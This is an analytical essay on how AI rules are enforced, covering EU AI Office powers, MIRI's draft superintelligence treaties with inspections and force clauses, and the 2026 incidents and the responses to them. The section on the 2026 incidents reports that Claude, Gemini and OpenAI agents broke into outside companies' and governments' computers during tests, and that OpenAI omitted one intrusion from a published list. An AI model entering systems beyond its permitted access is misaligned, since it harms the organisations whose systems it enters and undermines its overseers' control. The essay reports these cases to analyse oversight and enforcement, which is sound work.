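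The division is hardest to apply to AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that agents complicate the split between national authorities and the AI Office and could delay a response. Suppose a small Spanish company builds a purchasing agent on an American model, and the agent starts placing fraudulent orders. The Spanish authority would supervise the agent, but the cause might be in the model, which only the Commission can investigate.

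### The first four months

Before August 2026, the AI Office depended heavily on companies' goodwill. In March, an official said that larger providers had been reluctant to share information (Bertuzzi, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*, 2026). In May, OpenAI offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5, but Anthropic had not yet agreed to give it access to Mythos (Agence Europe, *European Commission has welcomed OpenAI’s intention to give it access to GPT-5.5*, 2026).

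The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. GRIP's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* reports that the requests went to more than 30 companies and asked about security and copyright. The office called each one a "simple request". A company may decline a simple request under the rules for AI systems, but Article 91 makes no such exception for model providers, so ignoring one would be risky.

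In October the office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had broken into other companies' computers, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Lawyers disagreed about whether the Act applied, according to Constantin's *AI must remain under human direction* (2026). One likely difficulty is that the Act exempts testing a model before it goes on the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. The Commission could argue that a test no longer qualifies for the exemption once it reaches a real company's network. The developers could reply that they never intended to test anything outside the laboratory.

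In an investigation of this kind, the Commission may request information and test models without opening formal proceedings, which it does only when it is considering a fine. By mid-October 2026, it did not appear to have announced any proceedings or fines against model providers. That is unsurprising after two and a half months. Under the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission opened proceedings against the social network X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later.

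The law gives the Commission plenty of time to act, though it may have less in practice. It can fine a model provider up to five years after a breach, and each investigative step restarts that period, up to a maximum of ten years. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules that would set much the same limits for AI systems.

The law may entitle the office to a model's weights, but it also needs staff who know what to look for in them, and staffing may be the tighter limit. Only about 40 of the office's 140 employees were working on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the think tank Pour Demain judged the planned staffing inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose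 models by 2030.

### The order to keep Grok's records

The Commission's best-known attempt to preserve AI evidence came before these powers applied. Around the start of 2026, users of X asked its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs, and it produced large numbers of sexualised images of women, and some of children.

On 8 January the Commission ordered X to keep all its internal documents and data about Grok until the end of the year, extending an earlier order about X's algorithms and the spread of illegal content. The order rested on the Digital Services Act, the law on online platforms, which lets the Commission make very large platforms keep documents it may need to judge their compliance. The Commission opened a formal case about Grok only on 26 January, so it protected the evidence at least two and a half weeks before it had to set out any formal suspicion.

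National authorities acted separately under other laws. French ministers had reported the images to prosecutors in early January, and the Paris prosecutor added them to an existing criminal investigation of X. On 3 February French police searched X's Paris offices with support from Europol, the EU's police agency. Later that month the Irish data protection authority, which supervises X because the company's European headquarters is in Dublin, opened an inquiry into X's use of personal data.

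The two levels complemented each other. The Commission's order could cover the whole subject at once but depended on X to obey it. The French police could seize material without X's cooperation, but only what they could reach from Paris. If X had destroyed documents after the order, the Commission could have fined it, and a French court might have counted the destruction against it.

The 2026 amendment responded to the Grok affair in two ways. From 2 December 2026 it bans AI systems that make realistic intimate images of people without their consent, if that is their purpose or if their makers have not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. It also gives the AI Office the same kind of power to order a company to keep its records. The articles on general-purpose models contain no such power. This gap is worth closing, because a provider could delete training logs before the Commission knew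 enough to ask for them.

Documents preserved under one law may still be hard to use under another. The amendment's preamble states that information obtained under the Digital Services Act can support an AI Act case only if the company agrees, and vice versa. The AI Office could presumably avoid this by asking X for the same documents again under the AI Act. The amendment also lets the office use the information it collects about AI systems only for the purposes of the Act, so it could not simply pass a file to a prosecutor who wanted to charge an executive with fraud. An international AI body would need clearer rules on how its records can be used in criminal court.

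### Why the EU can punish companies

The EU's founding treaties let it pass regulations that bind people and companies directly, without a national law to carry them out. A company therefore can't escape the duties of a model provider by moving to a member state that neglected to pass a law. The Chemical Weapons Convention relies on national laws, and a third of its parties were left without complete legislation. The Act avoids this problem, at least for the part that the Commission enforces.

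Companies can also appeal to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which can cancel, reduce or increase the Commission's fines. In 2009 the Commission fined the chip maker Intel €1.06 billion for unfairly excluding a rival. EU judges cancelled the fine in 2022 because of flaws in the Commission's economic analysis. The case shows that the court is a real check on the Commission, and also that a determined company can postpone the outcome for more than a decade.

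The Commission has no bailiffs, so it relies on the member states to collect its fines. Under the EU treaties, a national authority checks only that the Commission's decision is authentic, and the Commission can then enforce it through the national courts like an ordinary debt. This does not work outside the EU. American courts, for example, generally refuse to collect fines for foreign governments. To collect from a company based outside the EU, the Commission would have to rely on the company's European assets and its wish to keep European customers.

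The EU can also punish its members. The Commission can take a government that breaks EU law to the Court of Justice, which can order the government to pay a penalty. In 2021 the court ordered Poland to pay €1 million a day for keeping a disciplinary system for judges that the court had told it to suspend. When Poland didn't pay, the Commission deducted the money from Poland's EU funds. The IAEA and the OPCW have no comparable power, mainly because they don't send their members large sums they could withhold.

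These advantages took decades to build, and they have limits. The Act exempts AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so a government could keep its most dangerous project outside the Commission's authority. The largest developers are also American, and their government can retaliate. Less than three weeks after the fine on X, the United States barred Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act, from entering the country. It had already used entry bans against officials of the International Criminal Court. The Commission almost certainly has the legal power to act on its own finding, but the chance that it will do so under political pressure, which is *a* in the deterrence formula, may be a good deal lower.

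The Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law lacks the EU's institutions, and each party must set up its own oversight. The Council is separate from the EU, has 46 member states and is best known for the European Court of Human Rights. It opened the convention for signature in September 2024, and the EU, Britain and the United States signed on the first day. Within two years of joining, each party must report on what it has done. A Conference of the Parties, made up of all the member governments, discusses the reports, makes recommendations and helps settle disputes amicably.

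The Conference cannot inspect a company or fine anyone. Each party may choose whether to apply the convention's duties to private companies directly or to deal with their risks by other means, and activities that protect national security are exempt. These weak powers probably helped to attract signatures, since the United States was unlikely to sign a treaty that let foreign officials demand OpenAI's weights.

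### Twenty jurisdictions without a leading developer

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) surveys the laws, guidance, strategies and draft laws of twenty jurisdictions, counting the EU as one. It excludes jurisdictions where a developer has trained a model with more than about 10^26 FLOP, which rules out the United States and China. France and Canada were borderline cases because Mistral and Cohere train general-purpose models there, but with less computation.

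They sorted individual provisions into four areas: assessing serious risks, evaluating models, prohibiting certain uses or abilities, and reporting incidents. They recorded confirmed gaps as well as rules, and local experts helped to check the results. The figures describe the position on 30 July 2026:

- Sixteen of the twenty had provisions in at least three areas, and eleven had something in all four.
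- Only five had more than one provision in every area.
- Only 22% of the provisions were in binding law.
- Prohibitions covered what people do with a system almost four times as often as what the system is able to do.

Almost every evaluation body in the sample lacked the power to act on what it found. No jurisdiction outside the EU legally required developers to have their models evaluated. A government institute might therefore discover that a model helps people make weapons and have no legal means to keep it off the market.

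Counting provisions gives a vague clause as much weight as a detailed duty backed by a large fine. The choice of countries also makes the EU look more unusual than it is. California, for instance, has binding rules for developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but the study did not cover it. The main result is still believable, since most of the governments studied have no leading developer on their territory to inspect.

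The EU has the same problem and relies on its market instead. Schwab and colleagues describe a disagreement about how far this can change what developers do elsewhere. One view is that European rules change little outside Europe, because a developer can sell the same model everywhere and write fuller risk reports for Europe. The opposing view is that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models apply to the model itself, and that making a separate version for each market would cost too much. The second view is more convincing for changes made during training, which are expensive to repeat, than for filters and usage limits, which a company can switch on only for European customers.

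## The 2025 draft treaties on superintelligence

The EU can fine a developer for selling a risky model in Europe, but the AI Act does not stop anyone from training one. In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, published two draft treaties that would ban the training itself. Its researchers expect artificial superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than people at all mental tasks) to kill everyone if developers build it with anything like today's methods.

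*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would create an International Superintelligence Agency with a council of fifteen states. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published in November 2025, would give the main decisions to a council with two founding members, the United States and China. A smaller technical body would coordinate the work.

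The two drafts share much of their wording. Both ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Anyone with a cluster more powerful than sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, must keep it in a declared building under constant monitoring. Both also restrict research that would make AI more capable or cheaper to train. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the cap, and both drafts would let people keep using them.

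No state appears to have adopted either draft, and MIRI's researchers concede that the political will does not exist yet.

### Who would do what

| Task | Agency draft | Two-power draft |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor chips and training | The agency's inspectors | The parties, with the technical body coordinating. The United States and China each verify independently as well |
| Interview researchers | The agency | American and Chinese officials |
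| Approve a challenge inspection | A majority of the fifteen-member council | The United States and China together |
| Conduct the inspection | Agency officials whom both the accuser and the accused accept | Inspectors whom both the accuser and the accused accept |
| Declare a breach | A majority of the council | The United States and China together |
| Penalise companies and researchers for banned research | A national agency in each country | A national agency in each country |
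| Penalise a company for an oversized training run | Each state, under its own law | Each state, under its own law |
| Restrict trade in chips | Each state, which may sell only what the agency authorises | Each state, which may sell only what the technical body authorises |
| Freeze assets and ban visas | Each state | Each state |

Both drafts therefore leave it to governments to punish people and companies, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. They differ mainly in who votes. In the agency draft, the five permanent members of the UN Security Council have seats on the council and the other parties elect ten more, but no member has a veto. In the two-power draft, both founding members must agree to anything new, and each can also veto decisions of the technical body. The founding members could admit other states to the council later.

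MIRI's researchers describe the two-power council as modelled on the IAEA's Board. The resemblance is slight, since the Board is much larger and decides by majority. They make a stronger case on practical grounds, arguing that the United States and China lead the field, that no agreement could work without both countries, and that a small council can change the rules quickly.

That speed has a serious drawback for other countries, which would accept inspections and limits on their chips without having a vote. The two powers could amend the whole agreement for everyone by agreeing with each other. The agency draft has the opposite problem, because a single party can block an amendment.

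The drafts also treat permitted training differently. Under the agency draft, a developer planning a run of 10^23 FLOP can start if the agency does not reply within 30 days, a period the agency can extend. Under the two-power draft, inspectors from the United States and China must be on site and approve the run in writing. A Brazilian university training a fairly small language model would need approval from both countries' inspectors, unless its project fell under an exception for work such as medical technology.

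### The invented company under the agency draft

The invented company planned to use 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, about sixteen times what either draft allows, on 5,000 chips in state B. The agency's inspectors would normally already be watching a cluster of that size, so suppose that A, B and C have all joined the treaty but B never declared the data centre.

On the tenth day of the run, an engineer who works there reports it to C's government. Both drafts protect employees, contractors, officials and suppliers who report a violation in good faith, as well as their families. A confidentiality agreement cannot bar the engineer from reporting, the parties must offer asylum, and a government that retaliates breaks the treaty. The engineer could also have written to the agency, which must run a secure channel and accept anonymous reports.

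Nuclear safeguards have no comparable protection, so this improves on the IAEA model, but it has gaps. Asylum is of little use to someone who cannot leave B. MIRI's researchers also think governments may need to supplement the 1951 Refugee Convention before AI whistleblowing counts as grounds for refuge. They considered cash rewards too, but warn that a government might see these as paying its citizens to defect.

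C now notifies B, the agency's Director-General and the council. The deadlines in Article XI of the agency draft start to run:

| Time since C's notice | What must have happened | Computation finished |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | C has raised its concern | 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 36 hours | B has acknowledged it | 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 5 days | B has given an explanation | 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 6 days | The council has voted for an inspection | 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP |
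| 7 days | B has let the inspectors in | 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP |

The draft sets no deadline for the council's vote, so the table assumes it takes a day. C could save most of the week by asking for an inspection immediately, since Article X lets any party do so on credible information about a violation. Either way, the company has already passed the cap, but more than 80% of its run is still to come, so a week is fast enough to matter. It would be too slow for a company with 50,000 chips, which could finish the same run in nine days.

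At least eight of the fifteen council members must vote for the inspection. This is a stricter requirement than the Chemical Weapons Convention's, under which an inspection goes ahead unless the council votes to stop it. Unlike the Convention, the draft also doesn't bar B from voting if it has a seat on the council.

Once the council approves, B has 24 hours to open the site. Until then, officials can watch the building and search anyone who leaves, which chemical inspectors may not do. The weak point is the choice of inspectors, because each member of the team needs B's approval. The agency keeps lists of approved inspectors to prevent disputes on arrival, but a government that wants to delay could still object to the names. A government could face at most twenty such inspections a year unless the council raised the limit.

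If the inspectors find the run, a majority of the council can declare that B broke the treaty. It then has four main options:

- It can require more monitoring of B's computers or more limits on their use.
- It can require B to give up AI hardware.
- It can call for sanctions.
- It can recommend that other states take "Protective Actions", which include force.

All four are aimed at B as a state. The council cannot fine the company, arrest its directors or send anyone to remove the chips. Article IV requires B to halt the run, which in practice means B's police or the data centre's operator must switch off the machines. A has duties too, because the same article forbids a party to let "any entity within its jurisdiction" exceed the cap. A's regulator and courts would be responsible for punishing the company and its directors, and C could refuse chips and visas.

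Neither draft helps much with the trials. Both require each party to ban oversized runs, but they prescribe no penalty and contain nothing on extradition or on evidence for a criminal court. Inspectors pass relevant information to the council, but neither draft has a procedure for giving the logs to a prosecutor in A. The engineer's identity must also stay secret unless disclosure is strictly necessary. An anonymous tip is enough to start an inspection, but a court would need more evidence. The drafters could fix most of these gaps by adding one article.

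### The same vote with two members

Under the two-power draft, C's request would go to the United States and China. The deadlines are the same, but the council must approve the inspection by consensus. China can therefore block the inspection if it is B, as can the United States if it is A and wants to protect its company. If B is a smaller country, it needs only one council member to block the inspection for it.

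If each council member independently has a 70% chance of supporting an inspection, both members of a two-state council would support it 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7), while at least eight members of a fifteen-state council would do so 95% of the time. If the chance were only 40%, the figures would fall to 16% and 21%. Real governments vote with their allies, so the first gap would usually be smaller. But when the suspect is one of the two founding members in a two-state council, it is very unlikely to approve the inspection, so the other member's opinion hardly matters. The deterrence formula's *f*, the chance that detection leads to a finding, is then close to zero.

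MIRI's researchers propose that the United States and China verify compliance independently. Each would run its own monitoring programme, using satellites, intercepted signals and other intelligence. Neither would be allowed to hide anything from the other's satellites or interfere with them. The technical body would have to give both countries everything it receives, unfiltered, and inspectors from both would be present at approved training runs. If China vetoed a challenge inspection on its territory, the United States would still have these other sources of information.

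This answer is sensible for very large, visible sites. The drafters think intelligence agencies can probably locate data centres with around 10,000 H100 chips or the equivalent, but they are unsure about those with 1,000. The hypothetical company's 5,000 chips fall in between. If American intelligence noticed a suspicious building of that size in China, someone would still have to go inside to learn what the chips were doing, and China could prevent that.

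Under independent verification, the United States and China would also each reach a private conclusion, whereas the agency draft would produce a public finding. A third country would have to decide whether to trust an American accusation or a Chinese denial. American and Russian inspectors checked each other's missiles in a similar way under the START treaties, but those treaties had no other parties that needed to know the results.

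Article X of the two-power draft requires the technical body to protect whistleblowers' identities, but also to pass all relevant information to the United States and China. If a Chinese engineer reported a hidden Chinese data centre, the body could hardly do both. Even an unnamed report might reveal who wrote it, because few people would know the details. The agency draft avoids this conflict because it does not promise any government unfiltered access to information.

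The two-power draft adds one power that could stop a run directly. Its possible monitoring methods include chips that the council can disable remotely if it cannot verify what they are doing. Engineers would still have to develop secure chips of this kind, and both council members would presumably have to agree before any were disabled.

### Interviews, penalties and an international crime

A ban on research is harder to police than a cap on training, because a researcher with a new idea may need only a laptop. Both drafts therefore provide for monitoring people as well as machines. MIRI's researchers estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom a few hundred are probably critical to the most advanced work. Inspectors could interview a large share of a group that small.

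Under the agency draft, the agency's staff would interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations, and they could track researchers' jobs and whereabouts. The two-power draft has the United States and China conduct the interviews and place the auditors, and it omits the word "whereabouts". It also lets a researcher's own government sit in on the interview to prevent misconduct. This protects a French scientist from bullying by foreign officials, but it could also stop a Chinese or American scientist from admitting to a secret government project.

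Each party must set up or empower a national agency to handle penalties. The penalties must be proportionate and strong enough to deter, and states must change their laws where necessary. As a precedent, the drafters cite the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which set fines and prison terms for revealing nuclear secrets. In most countries an agency can impose a fine but only a court can send someone to prison, so serious cases would go to national courts.

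The drafters also see a role for incentives. The treaty would put many AI researchers out of work, and some might take jobs in a secret programme. In 1994 governments founded the International Science and Technology Center to keep former Soviet nuclear scientists employed on peaceful projects. A similar scheme for AI researchers might prevent more violations than the threat of prison would.

A footnote to Article IX of the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft contains the most ambitious idea about punishment. It suggests that parties explore extending crimes against humanity, one of the ICC's four crimes, to a researcher who deliberately seeks to develop superintelligence "at the expense of the people of Earth". The two-power draft repeats the suggestion, but neither draft creates the crime.

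The crime would be hard to create this way. Crimes against humanity currently require a widespread or systematic attack on civilians, and the accused must know about the attack. A researcher who trains a model has not yet attacked anyone, and most of those working towards superintelligence believe it would benefit people. A prosecutor would have to prove that the accused meant to build it at humanity's expense, so the footnote's wording would cover almost none of them.

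An offence of knowingly exceeding the compute cap would be much easier to prove because it would not depend on what the researcher hoped the model would do. But it would look odd beside murder and enslavement, and the ICC could not try citizens of a member state that had rejected the amendment. States could get most of the benefit by criminalising the same conduct at home and agreeing to extradite anyone they do not prosecute.

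### Force as a last resort

Since sanctions may come too late to stop a training run, Article XII of each draft allows parties to use force, and the wording is nearly identical. The procedure goes like this:

1. A party has "credible evidence" that a state or anyone else is working towards superintelligence in breach of the treaty, or is about to.
2. Unless the matter is urgent, the party first tries milder measures such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council.
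3. If these fail, it may sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize the chips or destroy them in a military strike. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and must not serve as a pretext for taking territory or changing a government.
4. It publishes a statement of what it is attacking, why, and what would make it stop.
5. The council reviews the action afterwards.

A party can attack without a vote, so each party judges the evidence for itself. It may attack a state that never joined the treaty. A state that leaves must give twelve months' notice and get rid of its large clusters and chip-making equipment in that time, and it can still be attacked afterwards. The other parties promise not to retaliate for an attack that meets the treaty's conditions.

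The review is stronger in the agency draft, where a majority of the council can find that an attack was unjustified and the council must report to a conference of all the parties. In the two-power draft, such a finding appears to need consensus, so if the United States bombed a data centre in a third country, it could block a finding against itself.

Article II broadens this power because both drafts treat unauthorised AI development that breaks the limits as an attempt to create superintelligence, whatever the developer intended. The invented company's model would need slightly less computation than outside estimates give for GPT-4, a 2023 model. MIRI's researchers say they set the cap below the level at which they expect AI to be dangerous. A state could therefore claim a right to bomb a data centre over a model that the drafters would probably consider harmless, limited only by the requirement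 that force be necessary and proportionate.

The drafters base all this on self-defence, which Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves. They reason that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten every country, and that it could arrive too fast for anyone to respond once it existed. Countries would therefore have to act in self-defence before it was built. The agency draft's writers admit in its introduction that they are "not well-versed in international law".

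International lawyers would have strong objections. The UN Charter forbids states to use force against one another, and Article 51 makes an exception "if an armed attack occurs". Training a model is not an armed attack. Many lawyers accept that a state may also strike first when an attack is imminent, usually citing an 1840s test that requires the need to act to leave "no moment for deliberation". Few accept a right to destroy something because it might become dangerous later. When Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 and claimed self-defence, the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the strike.

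A defender of the drafts could reply that what matters is the last chance to prevent the harm. If a project were days from producing a system that nobody could control, waiting for an attack would mean losing the ability to respond. This is a serious argument, and lawyers have made similar ones about nuclear weapons and terrorism. But it requires good evidence that the specific project is that close, and a breach of the 10^24 cap is not such evidence.

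The treaty cannot solve the problem by declaring such attacks lawful, because the UN Charter prevails over any conflicting treaty. States can consent to foreign force on their own territory, and the African Union's founding treaty lets the Union intervene in a member state in cases such as genocide. Parties to an AI treaty might argue that they had consented in the same way. However, the African Union requires a decision by its members' leaders, while the MIRI drafts leave the decision to whichever state wants to attack. Consent also does not justify an attack on a state that never joined or has left, and those are the states most likely to be building a forbidden system.

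Milder actions would be easier to defend. Under the general law of state responsibility, a state harmed by another's breach may respond with proportionate measures that would otherwise be unlawful, provided they involve no force. That rules out an airstrike but might allow a cyber operation that stopped a training run in a party's territory without damaging anything.

The drafters cite the Stuxnet computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, the bombing of Iraq in 1998 and the strikes on Iran in June 2025 as evidence that states already behave this way. These examples show that powerful states will attack weapons programmes, but not that the attacks were legal. After the strikes on Iran, inspectors lost track of its enriched uranium. An attack on a data centre could similarly leave inspectors knowing less about a country's remaining chips.

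Writing the rules down still has some value. MIRI's researchers argue that governments would threaten force anyway, that an explicit threat deters better, and that a treaty can at least limit it. They chose deadlines of hours and days in the hope that states would wait for a ruling before acting. The limits would be more convincing if states needed the council's approval before using force, except in a real emergency. Even then, the power would mainly threaten countries that cannot retaliate. Neither the United States nor China is likely to bomb the other's data centres, since both have nuclear weapons.

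### Two other proposals from 2025

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which *International Agreements on AI Safety* recommended in March 2025, has no clause on the use of force and leaves more of the investigation to national bodies. Government AI safety institutes would set the compute threshold, test models above it and decide whether their risk was unacceptable. Accredited private auditors could check a developer's security and management, and cloud companies would report how much computing power their customers used. An international institution might conduct inspections, mainly to reduce suspicion between states. If the institutes judged a model too dangerous, its government would have to make the developer pause. The proposal gives states "ultimate responsibility" for enforcement and does not list penalties.

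*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* puts more of the investigation at the international level. An international body would keep registers of advanced chips and the equipment for making them, and would coordinate inspections of factories and suppliers. National authorities would do most of the punishing:

- Customs officers would seize undeclared chips.
- Export agencies would refuse licences to suspicious buyers.
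- Regulators would fine manufacturers that exceeded their production quotas, or suspend their licences.
- Cloud companies would have to identify large customers and turn away those they could not verify, or face fines and possibly prosecution.

The international body could also trigger some penalties itself. For example, if it found an undeclared transfer of chip-making equipment, it could start a process that cut the offender off from further supplies and led to coordinated sanctions. Under the proposal, however, the body keeping the chip register may have no formal authority over states. In that case it would publish a warning, and the governments and suppliers that control the chips would decide whether to act on it.

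## AI incidents and new AI organisations in 2026

The treaty drafts of 2025 focus on catching companies or governments that secretly train forbidden models, but the 2026 incidents involved models that developers were allowed to build. During tests, some of these models broke into other organisations' computers. No worldwide body had authority over these incidents, so companies, national regulators, the EU and private litigants dealt with them.

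### Who investigated the break-ins

Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models entered outside systems without permission, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. Meta confirmed a similar incident, and in September The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had entered the systems of three companies.

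OpenAI had the longest list. These cases come from Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, a commentary very critical of the companies:

| When (2026) | Whose systems | How the case came out |
|---|---|---|
| June | Australia's public health system, Medicare | OpenAI learned of it in August and told the government on 10 September. The prime minister later made it public |
| Middle of the year | The US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission | Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, found it, and OpenAI confirmed it |
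| July | Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models | OpenAI published a statement |
| 20 September | Görgen does not name the victim | OpenAI admitted it |

Anthropic investigated its own models, judged that they had acted recklessly and published the results. This was fairly candid, but a company that investigates itself also chooses what to publish. According to Görgen, OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare intrusion but left it off a list of incidents that it released a few days later.

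In such a case, the developer usually has a record of the model's instructions, reasoning and commands, while the organisation whose systems the model entered has its own server logs. An investigator needs both, because the developer's record might show that the model sent a command but not what the command did on the organisation's servers. Neither Mascellino nor Görgen reports that any public authority had obtained both sets of records.

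Half of this evidence can be lost if notification is slow. OpenAI gave notice on 10 September, 72 to 101 days after the Medicare intrusion in June. Many organisations overwrite their server logs after one to three months, so an investigator who started work on 10 September might have found nothing on the Australian side.

Australia could investigate a crime against its health system under its own law, but its police could not search OpenAI's offices in San Francisco. Australia and the United States both belong to the 2001 Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which lets a state pursuing a criminal case ask another to have computer data preserved for at least 60 days while it prepares a formal request. This may be the quickest way for a foreign government to secure a developer's logs, but it must first know about the intrusion.

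A legal duty to report incidents would help, but existing duties have gaps. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office, usually within 15 days. The definition mostly covers incidents that kill or injure people or cause catastrophic harm, so a break-in that hurts nobody may not count.

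British government testers reported a separate case that Anthropic's assessment does not cover. Government testing of this kind helps investigators because an institute that runs a test on its own computers can read the logs without asking the developer. An international AI body could get the same benefit by running some tests itself, although it would then also be responsible for keeping the models contained.

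### Demands for documents and testimony

By October the EU's AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, is running the main known inquiry. In mid-October, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the agency had demanded documents from both companies. The inquiry began in the summer and reportedly covers safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported that the FTC had demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

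If a company refuses, the FTC can ask a federal judge to order it to comply. Neither Transluce's researchers nor the Australian government had that power.

The FTC has to fit the incidents into consumer law, which forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. A break-in at a government website is not obviously either. The agency would have a stronger case if a developer had assured customers that its safeguards worked while its own staff warned that they didn't. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored employees' security concerns months before the Hugging Face attack. No published finding appears to settle whether OpenAI also misled its customers.

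Even if the FTC proves deception, it usually cannot fine a company for a first offence. It normally obtains an order governing the company's future conduct and can seek fines if the company breaks it. Facebook accepted an order about its privacy promises in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle charges of violating it. An AI developer could release several generations of models in those seven years.

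Much of the inquiry is not public, including the companies' answers and whether the FTC has received the logs of the break-ins. American law keeps most of this material confidential during an investigation. But the US SAFE WEB Act of 2006 lets the FTC share evidence with foreign enforcement agencies, and collect it for them, if the conduct resembles something the FTC could pursue itself. An AI treaty could use a similar arrangement, in which national regulators compel companies to produce documents and then pass them to the secretariat or to another state's prosecutors.

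Private plaintiffs may also obtain the evidence. An advocacy group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and the law firm Gerstein Harrow have filed a class action against OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face attack. Duball reports that they accuse the company of violating California's computer crime law and argue that it cannot defend itself by saying that the agent acted autonomously. If the case survives its early stages, OpenAI will have to give the plaintiffs relevant documents, and the judge could penalise it for destroying any. The plaintiffs may struggle to show that the attack caused them a loss.

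Criminal charges would be harder to bring. Hacking laws generally require a person to have entered a system knowingly or intentionally, and an engineer who believed a model was in a closed test did not intend this. Ignoring warnings looks more like negligence, which is usually not enough. States that want to prosecute such cases would probably need a new offence of testing a dangerous model without adequate containment, and an AI treaty could require its parties to create one.

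By early December 2026, no public authority appears to have fined a developer for the break-ins.

### The White House commitments

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and senior executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed a two-page Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. It asks companies that train the most advanced models to set up four layers of control:

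1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and prevent it from entering computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator carries out what the text calls "independent assessments", as quoted in Free Press Journal's *Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026).
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

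The first version had no dates, but in early December the companies agreed some with the government's AI task force, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. The auditor's work has no deadline.

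The one real merit of these promises is speed. If the companies keep them, all six will have outside auditors under contract within about three months of the signing, which no treaty could achieve. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, and acknowledged in the text that legislation may eventually make sense.

But the arrangement is a very weak form of enforcement. Duball notes that Trump called it "morally binding" and that the White House announced no mechanism for enforcing it. The companies choose and pay their auditors, and Görgen points out that no public authority receives the audit reports. Even an independent committee may have limited influence at Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the voting shares and can replace the board.

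Companies already have their accounts audited in much this way, and auditors' financial ties to their clients are a known weakness. The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after its auditor approved misleading accounts while earning large consulting fees from the company. Congress then created a public board that inspects auditors and can punish them. The White House commitments contain nothing similar for AI auditors.

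Trump defended self-policing by saying it is "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models". He expects the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA to deal with any harm that models cause. Duball notes that Trump left out the FTC, the only American agency known to have demanded documents about the incidents.

The FTC might nevertheless be able to enforce part of the deal. If a company falsely tells the public that an independent auditor checks its controls, the statement could count as deceptive. Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump made the agency's chairman in 2025, is also a vice chair of the AI task force. His dual role could help the FTC learn whether the companies are keeping their promises, or make it reluctant to embarrass companies that the president has praised.

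According to Görgen, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also been planning their own body since July. It is provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and would define how companies report incidents. The companies hope to launch it by early 2027. Such bodies can be strict. FINRA, the industry regulator for American stockbrokers, fines and expels members, but the law requires most brokers to join it, and a government agency supervises it. An AI company could leave a purely private authority if it disliked a ruling.

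### Britain's Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed that the G20, a forum of large economies that includes the United States and China, agree to a broader "Manchester Compact" on AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027. The outline has four parts: human control of AI, openness about risks and incidents, checks by independent experts, and use of AI for public benefit.

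This table compares what the Compact's outline and the White House commitments contain on each enforcement step.

| Step | White House commitments | Manchester Compact |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Each company monitors its own models | Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly |
| Inspection | An auditor hired by the company checks its controls | Independent experts check how developers manage risks |
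| Evidence preservation | Nothing | Nothing |
| Finding | The auditor reports to a committee of the company's board | Nothing |
| Referral | Nothing | Governments hear about incidents, but nobody has a duty to act on them |
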